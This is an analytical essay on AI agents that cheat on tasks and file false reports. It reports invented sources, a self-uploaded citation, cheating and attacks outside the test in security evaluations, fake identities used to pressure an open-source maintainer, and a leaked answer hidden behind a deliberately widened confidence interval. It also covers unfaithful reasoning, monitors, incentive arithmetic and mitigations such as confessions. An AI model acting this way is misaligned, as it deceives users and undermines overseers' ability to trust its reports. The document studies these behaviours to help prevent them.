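The invented figures would have been just as harmful if the model had never looked for a key. In an honest report, the model would have told the user that the figures were unavailable. It could also have mentioned that somebody's key was exposed, which was worth knowing. Instead it attributed the invented figures to a respectable source, which may have made the user less likely to question them.

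In another case, reported by ITPro, the model was asked to name lakes larger than five square kilometres and to support the answer with a web citation. It worked out the answer with a program, so it had no web page to cite. It uploaded its file to the internet so that it could cite it, and did not tell the user.

Engadget says that the model's list of lakes was correct and that the model "cited itself". Hürriyet Daily News, describing what appears to be the same case, says that the upload succeeded but the attempt to cite it failed. If so, the user may never have received the false evidence. Either way, the plan would have met the literal requirement for a citation without serving its purpose. People ask for a source so that they can check an answer independently, and they couldn't have done that with a page that contained the model's own list.

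Testers could easily miss a case like this, because the final answer was right and the link would have worked. A grader that checks only whether a citation exists and supports the claim would have given it full marks.

The other two of OpenAI's six reports are mainly about actions. In one, models used an internal store of software as a message board, and in the other, agents shared files through a public website although the task allowed only local files.

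### When a false report pays

Suppose an agent has failed at a task and now has to report on it. The grader gives a reward of 1 to a report it accepts as a success and a smaller reward, r, to an honest admission of failure. If it catches a false claim of success, it imposes a penalty, c. It catches a fraction d of such claims. A false claim therefore earns 1 with probability 1 − d and loses c with probability d, which on average comes to

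(1 − d) − dc = 1 − d(1 + c).

The false claim pays better than the admission when this is greater than r, which means when

d < (1 − r) / (1 + c).

| Reward for admitting failure (r) | Penalty if caught (c) | A false report pays when the grader catches fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 80% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 20% |

The top row describes a grader that gives no marks for failure, whether or not the agent admits it. A grader that runs a set of tests and records only a pass or a fail works this way. An agent that falsely claims success gets full marks if the grader misses the false claim, and no marks if the grader catches it, which is the same score it would get for admitting failure. So unless the grader catches every false claim, falsely claiming success scores higher on average than admitting failure.

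Suppose that an admission of failure scores 0.2 points (r), a false claim that the grader catches loses 1 point (c), and the grader catches 30 percent of false claims. In 100 failed attempts that end in a false claim, 70 gain a point and 30 lose one, for a total of 40. In 100 that end in an admission, the total is 20. Training would therefore make false claims more common, without the model having to work any of this out. If the grader caught half of the false claims, they would average zero points and admissions would score higher.

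An overall detection rate above the threshold in the table doesn't prevent false claims if graders catch some kinds much less often than others. Suppose a grader catches 90 percent of false claims that a program works, because it can run the program, but only 10 percent of false claims about where a figure came from. With the same reward and penalty, a false claim about the program loses 0.8 on average, while one about the figure earns 0.8. If three quarters of false claims are about programs, the grader catches 70 percent overall, well above the threshold of 40 percent, but training will still teach the model to invent sources. As invented sources become more common and false claims about programs disappear, the overall detection rate will fall towards 10 percent.

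The same formula applies to an agent that got a result by a forbidden route, with r as the reward for a good result when the agent discloses the workaround. If a developer penalises every shortcut the agent admits to but can't find most of the shortcuts it doesn't admit to, r falls and the agent has more incentive to stay silent. OpenAI ran into a version of this problem when it penalised models' visible reasoning about hacks.

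In 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues made a similar argument about factual questions in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argued that models state falsehoods confidently partly because the usual tests reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can therefore raise a score but never lower it, so a model trained or selected on such tests will learn to guess when it doesn't know the answer.

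The formula applies to guessing if d is the chance that the guess is wrong and marked wrong. When r and c are both zero, guessing is the better choice whenever that chance is below 1, so a model should still answer when its guess is 95 percent likely to be wrong.

Kalai and colleagues proposed telling the model how confident it must be to answer and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. If the model should answer only when its confidence is above a fraction t, a wrong answer should lose t/(1 − t) points, which is 3 points at a threshold of 75 percent. With c = 3 and r = 0 in the formula, a guess raises the expected score only if its chance of being wrong is below a quarter, which matches the instruction. The formula also suggests that a penalty helps little when the grader seldom catches errors.

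The same incentive can lead a model to guess somebody's birthday or to give a false report, but the guess is easier to see as a mistake. The model doesn't know the birthday, and its guess may be right. An agent that has just failed a test usually has the failure in the text in front of it, and if it claims to have run a program that never ran, the claim can only be false. Whether a false report is a lie depends on intent, which can't be determined from the incentive alone.

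The formula shows when training would favour false reports, but not whether training caused any particular one. OpenAI's incidents fit it reasonably well, because they happened during training or evaluation and involved inventing figures instead of admitting there were none. The Replit agent's mistaken statement about its backup doesn't fit, because it is hard to think of a grader that would reward such a statement.

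### Cheating in AISI's security tests

The cases show that all four kinds of false report occur, but not how often. They are hard to count because a successful one makes the work look properly done. Researchers have mostly counted the workarounds instead.

AISI used an AI model as a monitor to read the full record of each run in its cyber security tests, including the reasoning where it was available. It had not prompted any of the models to cheat. The Decoder gives the share of runs in which each model tried to:

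| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

For GPT-5.4, this was 67 of 475 runs. If every model had the same number of runs, the difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would be about six runs, which could easily be chance. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview would be about 30 runs, which is harder to dismiss as chance.

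AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less. It concludes that the details of training matter a good deal, which agrees with Thaman's results on older models. But AISI tested only five models from two companies, too few to reveal a modest trend, so its result is better evidence against a steep rise in cheating than against any rise.

The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that were not part of the test, and probed the testing software for the flag. Some tried several methods in a single run. The most determined attempt came in a test that was impossible to solve because AISI had set it up wrongly. The model wrote a program, ran it on a service on the open internet, and tried to reach AISI's testing systems from there. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

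AISI treats its percentages as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cheating. This is reasonable if the monitor raised few false alarms, which AISI worked to reduce. AISI's staff also read through the records by hand, so to the best of AISI's knowledge, no cheating inflated its published results, but few customers of an AI agent will read the records themselves.

These rates are hard to apply to ordinary work, where they could be lower or higher. They could be lower because AISI had asked the models to attack computer systems, so a forbidden attack was only a small step from a permitted one. An agent preparing a sales summary would have to stray much further from its task. AISI's tests were also hard, and the earlier experiments suggest that models take more shortcuts when honest methods fail. But the rates could be higher because AISI's tests had explicit rules, while many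 users give none.

The figures also count attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked. AISI asked the models about these attempts but did not measure how often a model would mention the cheating unprompted in a final report, which is what most users would depend on.

### METR's incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps that were clearly against its user's intentions. Each case has two scores. "Overreach" is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what it was supposed to do, and "deception" covers the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal its actions. This is close to the distinction between what an agent does and what it reports, although "deception" also includes choosing a method because it is less likely to attract attention.

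Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both. In five, the agent took active steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. The agent did not effectively disable a monitor or erase the evidence from its logs in any of them, so METR says routine monitoring could have caught them all.

This is moderately good news, because it suggests that the log usually stays accurate even when the report does not. But the catalogue would look much the same if agents sometimes erased the evidence, because nobody would know about those incidents to submit them. METR acknowledges that there may be much worse incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report. It was still somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment, because this suggested that the company would also detect something more dangerous. That inference is weaker for dangerous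 behaviour that a model hides better than Sol hid its cheating.

The 25 out of 44 can't tell us how often overreaching agents conceal what they did, because of how METR chose the cases:

- Eighteen came from METR's own tests of models' abilities. It had found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, and picked the ones that seemed most interesting in a quick review.
- Another 24 came from public documents, and METR believes that most of these happened during real use. Anthropic's system cards supplied 21 of them and an OpenAI blog post supplied three.
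- Companies that took part in METR's assessment shared the remaining two anonymously.

METR's catalogue probably over-represents concealment, because an incident with a cover-up is more interesting than one without. The number of incidents from Anthropic reflects how much the company publishes about its models' misbehaviour, and a competitor that published nothing would not appear. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, which makes the catalogue more relevant to ordinary use. It is good evidence that agents sometimes overreach and conceal it while doing real work for people who were not trying to provoke them.

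METR sorts each incident into one of four levels of severity, and Claude Opus 4.7 then places the incident within that level. Seven of the incidents are Claude Opus 4.7's own. Any leniency towards itself could change only where those incidents sit within their levels, not the count of 25.

### Cheating among apparent successes

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that at least 16 percent of the runs that appeared to succeed on METR's longest tasks had involved hacking the test or cheating in some other way.

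This percentage has a different base from AISI's. AISI measured the share of all runs, including failed ones, that involved attempted cheating. METR looked only at runs that appeared successful and measured how many were not genuine successes. A user is usually in METR's position, because they see a finished piece of work and don't know about the failures.

The two figures can differ widely for the same agent. If an agent attempts 100 long tasks, completes 21 honestly and appears to complete another four by cheating, it has cheated successfully in 4 percent of its runs but in 16 percent of its apparent successes. As in the training arithmetic, harder tasks would raise the second figure even if the agent cheated no more often, so success on a hard task deserves more suspicion than success on an easy one.

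METR concludes that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to complete them. But its tasks don't represent ordinary work, because they test the limits of what models can do, and many are scored automatically, which gives agents a score to exploit that most office tasks lack. A person who asks for a market analysis, for example, doesn't provide an automatic scorer, but may also have no quick way to tell whether the analysis is good. METR's 16 percent is a minimum for its own longest tasks, and the figure for other work could be higher or lower.

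### Cases from users' conversations

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, analysed 180,000 transcripts of users' interactions with AI systems between October 2025 and March 2026, according to *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026). It found 698 cases in which an AI system had not acted in line with its user's intentions or had done something deceptive or covert.

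Dividing one number by the other gives roughly one case per 258 transcripts. This is not a reliable estimate of the rate of misbehaviour in everyday use, because accounts of the study differ on what the data were, and the transcripts may not be a fair sample of what people do with AI systems. If users had chosen which conversations to make public, the collection would contain too many alarming ones, because people don't often share uneventful ones.

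Another bias works in the opposite direction, because a transcript may contain only what the user and the model wrote to each other, without the log of the model's actions. A reader can then detect a false report only if the user noticed something wrong or the model later admitted it. For example, the conversation with the manager who had 200 invoices would have looked ordinary and ended with the manager thanking the model.

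The 698 cases also include more than false reports. A model that ignored an instruction and said so would count if its action went against the user's intentions. The total still suggests that the problem occurs outside laboratories and affects more than a few users.

To find out how often ordinary users receive a false report, researchers would need a random sample of real agent runs, with the log and final message for each. They could then measure how often agents use a workaround that the user would want to know about, and how often the final message fails to mention it. If agents used such a workaround in 5 percent of runs and failed to mention it in half of those, one run in 40 would end with a misleading report. An office that gave its agents 200 jobs a week would receive about five such reports each week, and could not tell from the messages which ones they were.

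## When such behaviour is deception, and why users feel deceived

A manager who discovers that her agent never read thirty of the invoices will probably say it lied to her. A programmer may reply that a language model can't lie because it only writes likely text. They could agree on everything the agent did and still disagree about whether it lied, because they mean different things by lying.

### Four definitions

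Philosophers have usually tied deception to intent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Unlike lying, deception doesn't require a statement. A man can deceive a thief by packing his bags where the thief can see him, so that the thief wrongly expects an empty house.

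A true statement can also deceive. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week. She answers, truthfully, that he has been ill for two weeks, although she went out with him the night before. Philosophers call such an answer a palter. An agent that reports three mismatched invoices and leaves out the thirty it didn't read misleads its reader in much the same way, but under the traditional definition it has deceived her only if it intended to mislead her.

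Some philosophers would loosen the definition. Under one amendment, the deceiver doesn't have to think the claim is false, as long as they don't believe it is true. For example, someone who has no idea whether a bridge is safe but persuades a friend that it is deceives her if the bridge turns out to be dangerous. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan went further and accepted unintentional deception, which many other philosophers would call misleading someone.

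*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception by AI systems without requiring intent, as the systematic production of false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. This definition avoids the dispute over whether AI systems have beliefs and goals, but it is very broad. The paper applies it to a language model that repeats the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, because the model's training rewarded predicting text and not accuracy. This example fits badly with the paper's own rule of thumb, which is to ask whether we would call the behaviour deceptive in a human, since a person who repeated the myth would just be wrong. A later survey with the same title (2025) draws on studies of animal signals and adds that the false belief must help to secure an outcome that benefits the system.

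Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a formal definition of deception that still requires intent but infers it from behaviour. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) explains the definition with a small game. The first player is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows its type and either defends or retreats. The second player sees that move but not the first player's type, and wants to attack only if the first player is weak. The first player earns 2 points if it is not attacked, and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

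A weak player that retreats gives itself away and earns only 1 point. If it defends, the opponent takes it for a strong one and holds back, so it earns 2. Always defending therefore averages 2.9 points, against 2.8 for playing honestly. The definition then works as follows:

- The opponent believes the player is strong if it acts as it would after seeing strength, and would have acted differently after seeing weakness.
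- The player intends to prevent the attack if it would drop the bluff once somebody guaranteed that no attack would come. It would, because a weak player could then retreat and earn 3 points.
- The player deceives its opponent if it intentionally causes the opponent's decision, the opponent has a false belief, and the player does not share that belief.

None of this requires looking inside the player's head. It does require knowing what the player would do in circumstances that may never arise.

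The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a fourth possibility in his essay *On Bullshit* (1986). A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to avoid it, but a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, apply this to language models by comparing what a model claims with what it appears to believe. They estimate the belief, p, from the probability the model gives to "true" in a multiple-choice question. The claim, y, is 1 if the model asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it. Writing r for the correlation between the two, their index is

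BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|.

Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it asserts only the first and third, r falls to 0.14 and the index rises to 0.86, because its claims are only weakly related to its beliefs. If it denies the first two and asserts the others, r is −0.99 and the index is again 0.01. A consistent liar and an honest speaker therefore score as equally far from indifference, and only the sign of r distinguishes them.

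Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment in a simulated shop, where an assistant advised customers who could see only the prices. They controlled what the assistant knew about whether the cheapest product had a feature the customer wanted. They compared Llama 3 8B, a small model, before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

| What the assistant had been told | Claimed the feature, before | Claimed the feature, after |
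|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The model's apparent beliefs changed much less than its claims. Liang and colleagues conclude that it had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it. They also call the false claims deception, although Frankfurt distinguishes indifference to the truth from lying. The model's answers still varied somewhat with the facts, so "indifferent" describes a tendency here. One could also dispute whether the probability a model assigns to a multiple-choice answer is a belief.

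### The hand that seemed to hold a ball

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues used human approval to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. Reviewers saw the hand from one camera angle. As Park and colleagues recount, the hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it looked as though it had grasped the ball when it had not touched it. The reviewers approved, and training reinforced the movement.

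The hand was not aware of any reviewer, so it misled people without deceiving them under the traditional definition. It clearly deceived them under the functional definition, because their false belief led to the reward.

Under the formal definition, whether the hand "intended" to win approval depends on whether we count the training process as part of the system. The definition applies to systems that would change their behaviour if their actions had different effects. Once training ends, the hand would keep hovering even if nobody reviewed its attempts. But the hand and its training process together do adapt. If reviewers had approved every attempt, whether or not the hand hovered, nothing would have led training to favour hovering.

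OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding visual cues that helped reviewers judge depth, which it could do without settling the question of intent.

### The open workaround and the hidden one

Claude Opus 4.5's airline-booking workaround isn't deception under any of these definitions. The model was open about upgrading the ticket in order to change the flight, so nobody formed a false belief, whether or not it treated the fare rules properly. If it had recorded the upgrade as a request for a more comfortable seat, the same booking could have deceived the airline.

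Concealment is much easier to see in a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. An earlier version of the model was told to estimate a number without reading the database records that contained the answer. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. It submitted the leaked figure without mentioning this. It also had to give a confidence interval, a range showing how uncertain the estimate was, and it deliberately widened the range so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight".

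A forum post, *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, quotes another passage from the card that gives a slightly different account. In this one, the model sees the answer, then tries to solve the problem independently and makes sure its submission isn't too accurate. The model hides what it has seen in both accounts.

If we take the written reasoning at face value, the traditional definition fits well. The figure may have been correct, but the model chose the range to give readers a false belief about where the figure came from. Frankfurt's account doesn't fit, because the model paid close attention to the truth so that it could appear appropriately uncertain.

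The functional definition is harder to apply here because it requires a systematic pattern. According to the passages in the forum post, Anthropic saw models conceal apparent rule-breaking in fewer than 0.001 percent of interactions during internal testing, and only in earlier versions. It is odd that the definition covers a hand that was unaware of its audience but may not cover a model that wrote down its plan to avoid suspicion.

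### False identities on the open internet

In August 2026 AISI's *Incident Report* described agents that had tried to deceive people outside a test. The agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them in a single run. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17, so it must have done this in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

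In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered coming back under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

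This plan could work only if someone believed the invented supporters were real. Under the traditional definition, you deceive someone only if they come to hold a false belief, whereas a lie is still a lie if the listener sees through it. If the maintainer never believed the supporters were real, the agent only attempted to deceive him.

It is less clear what the agent thought was happening. AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, leaves it uncertain how far the agent recognised that the people were real. If it thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise, it was acting more like someone bluffing in a computer game. That would affect how we judge the agent, but it would not change the maintainer's situation.

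Indifference to truth doesn't describe this case well either, since the agent shaped its story to be believable. It better describes some of the ordinary false reports. For example, when o3 claimed to have run programs that it couldn't run, it may just have written the kind of text that usually accompanies a checked answer.

### Evidence of intent

The most direct evidence is what a model writes in its chain of thought. The remark about a range that was not "implausibly tight" is hard to explain unless the model was anticipating a suspicious reader. But written reasoning can omit the real cause of an answer or invent another.

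Park and colleagues describe two experiments by Miles Turpin and colleagues that show this. In one, the correct answer to every example question was (a). The model then chose (a) for a new question and gave a convoluted argument for it. In the other, the model had to decide which of two people, a Black man or a White woman, was trying to buy drugs, and the researchers swapped the evidence between them. The model cited whatever details supported its guess and did not mention race or gender, although these determined the guess.

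Reasoning models have the same weakness. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked for cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25 percent of those cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. The researchers also trained models in environments with an exploitable reward. The models learned to use the exploit almost every time, but in most environments they mentioned it in less than 2 percent of cases.

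An incriminating chain of thought is much stronger evidence than an innocent one, because a model may plan to avoid suspicion without writing the plan down. Training can make this imbalance worse. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses a technical error affecting Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, in which Anthropic exposed about 8 percent of chains of thought to the reward function. Such exposure can teach a model to hide its intentions, as OpenAI's penalties on visible reasoning did.

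Anthropic found a mismatch between reasoning and action in one of its tests, according to the forum post on the Mythos card. Models had to continue work in which earlier steps had already begun to undermine safety research. The later version of Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent for Opus 4.6 and 4 percent for Sonnet 4.6. When the models continued the sabotage, Mythos Preview's output did not match its reasoning 65 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for Opus 4.6 and 8 percent for Sonnet 4.6.

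Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity by identifying features, which are patterns of activity that tend to appear with a particular subject. A separate tool describes the activity briefly in words. In the confidence-interval case, Anthropic found no worrying features when the model wrote the broad search, which supports the view that the model saw the answer by accident. Features associated with cheating became active once the answer appeared, and features associated with avoiding suspicion were active when the model chose the range.

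The timing is informative, but an active feature associated with cheating doesn't show an intention to cheat, since it would probably also be active in a model that was about to confess. The forum post quotes Anthropic's finding that features related to rule-breaking make the behaviour more likely in some contexts and less likely in others, apparently because they can also prompt caution. The tool's verbal descriptions need even more careful interpretation. In another case from the card, the tool produced phrases such as "This is getting interesting!", which read like a transcript of thoughts but are its summary of numbers.

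A better test, as the formal definition suggests, is to change what the model stands to gain and see whether its behaviour changes. Kimi K3 cheated much less often when its instructions mentioned a human auditor. Researchers could repeat the confidence interval task many times, sometimes telling the model that it may use any answer it comes across. If it reported a narrower range with permission, that would be good evidence that it had widened the range to hide the leak. If the range stayed the same, its written reasoning would seem less important than it does now.

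In a related case from training, the model was told not to use macros (small automated scripts). It used one anyway and added an unused line to its program declaring that it had not. Anthropic calls this an apparent attempt to fool automated checks, and found internal signs that the model was taking a grader into account. But it did not run a similar test to see whether these affected what the model did. If the grader was only a program, there was nobody to hold a false belief, so the traditional definition of deception would not cover the case even if the intent were clear.

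### Does intent matter for safety?

Some researchers think the field is too quick to describe models in mental terms. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that developers don't share, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied too heavily on anecdotes, and lacked a strong theory. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, for instance, at first thought his chimpanzee Nim was forming sentences, but after studying the recordings he concluded that much of the signing copied the trainers.

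This warning is fair for the confidence-interval case, a single transcript that Anthropic selected because it was striking. Summerfield and colleagues all worked at AISI, which a year later described the fake-identities case as "goal-directed deception". In the same report, AISI also used more cautious wording and conceded that its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour. In some runs, for example, faulty instructions made the challenge look unsolvable within the rules.

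Outside readers disagreed about how much this explained. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incident. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, read the published prompt and thought the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any.

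Schneier's reading may be right about the agent's relationship with AISI, but it doesn't settle whether the agent tried to deceive the maintainer, who had never agreed to any rules. Mitchell's point is stronger, because tricking people is an ordinary part of hacking. But AISI reports that some agents behaved this way when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Scientific American that similar behaviour at several companies suggests a stubborn problem, but that the science was too immature to show whether it was inevitable.

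Park and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems intend to deceive, though they think there are good arguments that some have beliefs and goals. Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggest that a language model plays roles and doesn't believe what it says. Park and colleagues reply that a model can then learn to play a deceptive role, which is just as risky. For example, a manager who pays thirty unchecked invoices loses the same money whether or not the agent intended to deceive.

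That is a good argument for acting on the harm, but a less convincing reason to ignore intent, because intent helps predict what a system will do after a fix. Better depth cues were enough to fix the problem with the hand, but a model that chooses its answers to avoid looking suspicious to a checker may adapt to a better checker. For safety, this tendency to adapt is the useful part of intent, and researchers can test for it without deciding whether a model has a mind.

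### "I ran the tests"

Users see none of this evidence when they read an agent's report. They see a sentence such as "I ran the tests and they all pass", which in ordinary English describes something the speaker did and remembers doing. The philosopher Thomas Carson, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that a liar invites someone to rely on a statement and then betrays that trust. Users rely on an agent's report in the same way, which helps explain why a false one feels like a betrayal even when nobody can show intent.

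A model can produce such a sentence because people write it when they finish a piece of work. The clearest example comes from CICERO, a system Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy with people by exchanging messages. After its servers failed for ten minutes during a game, another player asked where it had been, and CICERO replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues call this a bald-faced lie that may have helped CICERO by building trust. It may also have been imitation, since a human player who vanished for ten minutes might well say the same thing. In either case, the other player would have been left with a false belief.

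People also bring expectations from working with colleagues to their work with models. A colleague who says she ran the tests when she didn't risks her reputation, so we assume she had a reason and start to doubt her other work. That inference about character is harder to make about a model, whose false claim may come from a missing record or a badly designed reward. Doubting the rest of the model's report is still sensible, because the same cause may have affected other claims in it.

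Apologies add to the impression that an agent knew it was doing wrong, because they read as confessions. The gym agent, for example, apologised and promised to leave other people's bookings alone. But a model may apologise simply because its training made an apology likely after an angry accusation.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues asked models factual questions and then challenged their answers, including correct ones, by saying "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. It is a very old model, and newer ones may give in less often. Still, an admission that a user can get just by sounding doubtful is poor evidence of what happened, and worse evidence of why. Models also make the opposite error, as when those in AISI's security tests described their cheating as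 allowed. The log is a better guide to what an agent did, but neither an apology nor a denial reliably shows its motive.

### How people judge deceptive machines

Experiments suggest that people readily see intent in machines. In *Can a Robot Lie?* (2021), the philosopher Markus Kneer gave participants short stories about a speaker who was either a human or a robot. Participants were willing to say that the robot intended to deceive, and they judged its false statement to be a lie and blamed it to much the same extent as they did with a human. A user who feels that an agent lied is therefore reacting normally, but we can learn little about the agent from the strength of that feeling.

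People also object to some kinds of machine deception more than others. Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, had 498 people each read one of three stories:

- A care robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband will be home soon.
- A cleaning robot secretly films a visitor while it works.
- A robot in a shop complains of pain while moving furniture, although it feels none.

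Participants rated how deceptive the behaviour was and whether they approved of it, and explained whether anything could justify it. They found the secret filming the most deceptive and disapproved of it most. They were most accepting of the care robot's statement, although it was plainly false, and many thought that sparing the patient distress could justify it.

These were reactions to written stories about robots, and nobody in the study had lost money or data. But the results suggest that people may judge a hidden action more harshly than a false statement. If so, an agent that secretly uses somebody else's password could upset its user more than one that wrongly says a job is finished. Many participants also held the robots' developers or owners responsible for the deception.

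Ordinary readers agree less when the misleading text is subtle. Liang and colleagues ran two studies, with 1,200 and 300 participants, in which people judged whether AI-written passages contained palters (true but misleading statements), vague qualifiers, unsupported claims or empty rhetoric. Agreement ranged from 0.03 to 0.18, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two managers could read the same invoice summary, and one might feel deceived while the other saw nothing wrong.

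## How developers try to reduce workarounds and false reports

Both managers would presumably have preferred a summary that mentioned the thirty unread scans. Developers can try to get agents to write such summaries by repairing tasks and graders before training, and later by changing what training rewards and what an agent does when it gets stuck.

### Repairing tasks and graders

Loopholes are easiest to close before a model has earned any reward from them. Some of the most practical advice on finding them comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. CAISI used an AI tool to search the records of its past tests for cheating. In their overview of the results, Hamin and Edelman (2025) distinguish agents that find the answer somewhere they shouldn't from those that satisfy the automatic scorer without doing the task.

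On Cybench, a set of security challenges, agents succeeded in at least 0.3 percent of runs by looking up the solution online. On CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, the figure for successful cheating was 4.8 percent. Agents in that test have to exploit one particular flaw in a server, but some crashed it with a generic attack instead, and the scorer counted the crash as a success. These figures include only cheating that worked, unlike AISI's percentages.

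CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025) suggests deleting saved project histories and other files that reveal the answer, stopping agents from editing anything the scorer uses, and adding tests the agent can't see. CAISI decided to run its programming tests entirely offline. In security tests, it still lets agents install software and visit some approved websites, because agents had also used the internet for legitimate purposes such as reading documentation.

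CAISI also found faults in its own rules. One rule for CVE-Bench limited agents to the information and files they were given, but CAISI thought it reasonable for an agent to download the target's source code, as a human researcher often would. The new version allows the source code but bans published analyses of the flaw and ready-made attack code. CAISI also added a rule warning agents that crashing the server in any other way will count as a failure. Clearer rules also reduced false alarms from the tool that reviews the records.

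False alarms matter because successful cheating is rare. Suppose 30 of 10,000 runs involve cheating, and a reviewing model catches 90 percent of those but also flags 2 percent of the honest runs. It will flag 27 cheating runs and about 199 honest ones, so about one flag in eight is correct. Requiring two such models to flag a run would leave about 24 cheating runs and 4 honest ones if the models' mistakes were independent. Real models probably make some of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. CAISI combines the judgements of several models, shows them the intended solution, and recommends that people check the flagged runs.

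Discarding a test run because a reviewer found cheating does not change the model. But if a developer also uses that reviewer to set rewards, training will favour whatever cheating the reviewer misses. Similarly, penalties on visible reasoning taught models to hide their reasoning. It is safer to remove the loophole where possible and to keep the results of some checks out of training.

The Qwen team's pipeline checks that the known solution passes the tests, but this does not catch every impossible task. If the tests require something the description never mentions, the known solution still passes. To find such tasks, a person or another model has to attempt tasks from their descriptions alone, starting with those that no model ever solves.

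### Confessions

The model will sometimes fail even at a well-made task. Following the incentive formula, developers can give honest admissions some credit, but too much credit teaches the model to give up. Suppose success earns 1, an admission earns r, and a serious attempt loses 0.1 because the developer penalises long runs. Trying before admitting failure is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 0.1/(1 − r). That threshold is 12.5 percent when r is 0.2 and 50 percent when r is 0.8. At the higher value, the model would learn to abandon tasks that it could finish almost half the time.

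OpenAI has tried to avoid this trade-off by scoring the admission separately. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a second output, called a confession, which the model writes on request after its ordinary answer. The confession lists everything the answer should have done, including things the user didn't state, and assesses whether the answer did each one. It also lists any uncertainties and difficult judgement calls. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it.

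In one of OpenAI's examples, the user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model found it hard to count the words, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its real length. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the word counts. A confession from the invoice agent would have listed reading all 200 invoices as not done.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect training to favour honest confessions. If an honest attempt at a hard program has a 10 percent chance of passing the tests and a hack has a 50 percent chance, training will favour the hack. A lie in the confession might also fool its grader half the time, but an honest admission is easy to write and check, because the model can point to the hack. If the grader accepts honest admissions more than half the time, they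 earn more reward on average than lies.

OpenAI tested this by having a weak grader that was bad at counting words score both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool the grader in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of its failures. This is encouraging, though a false word count is unusually easy to check once someone has pointed it out.

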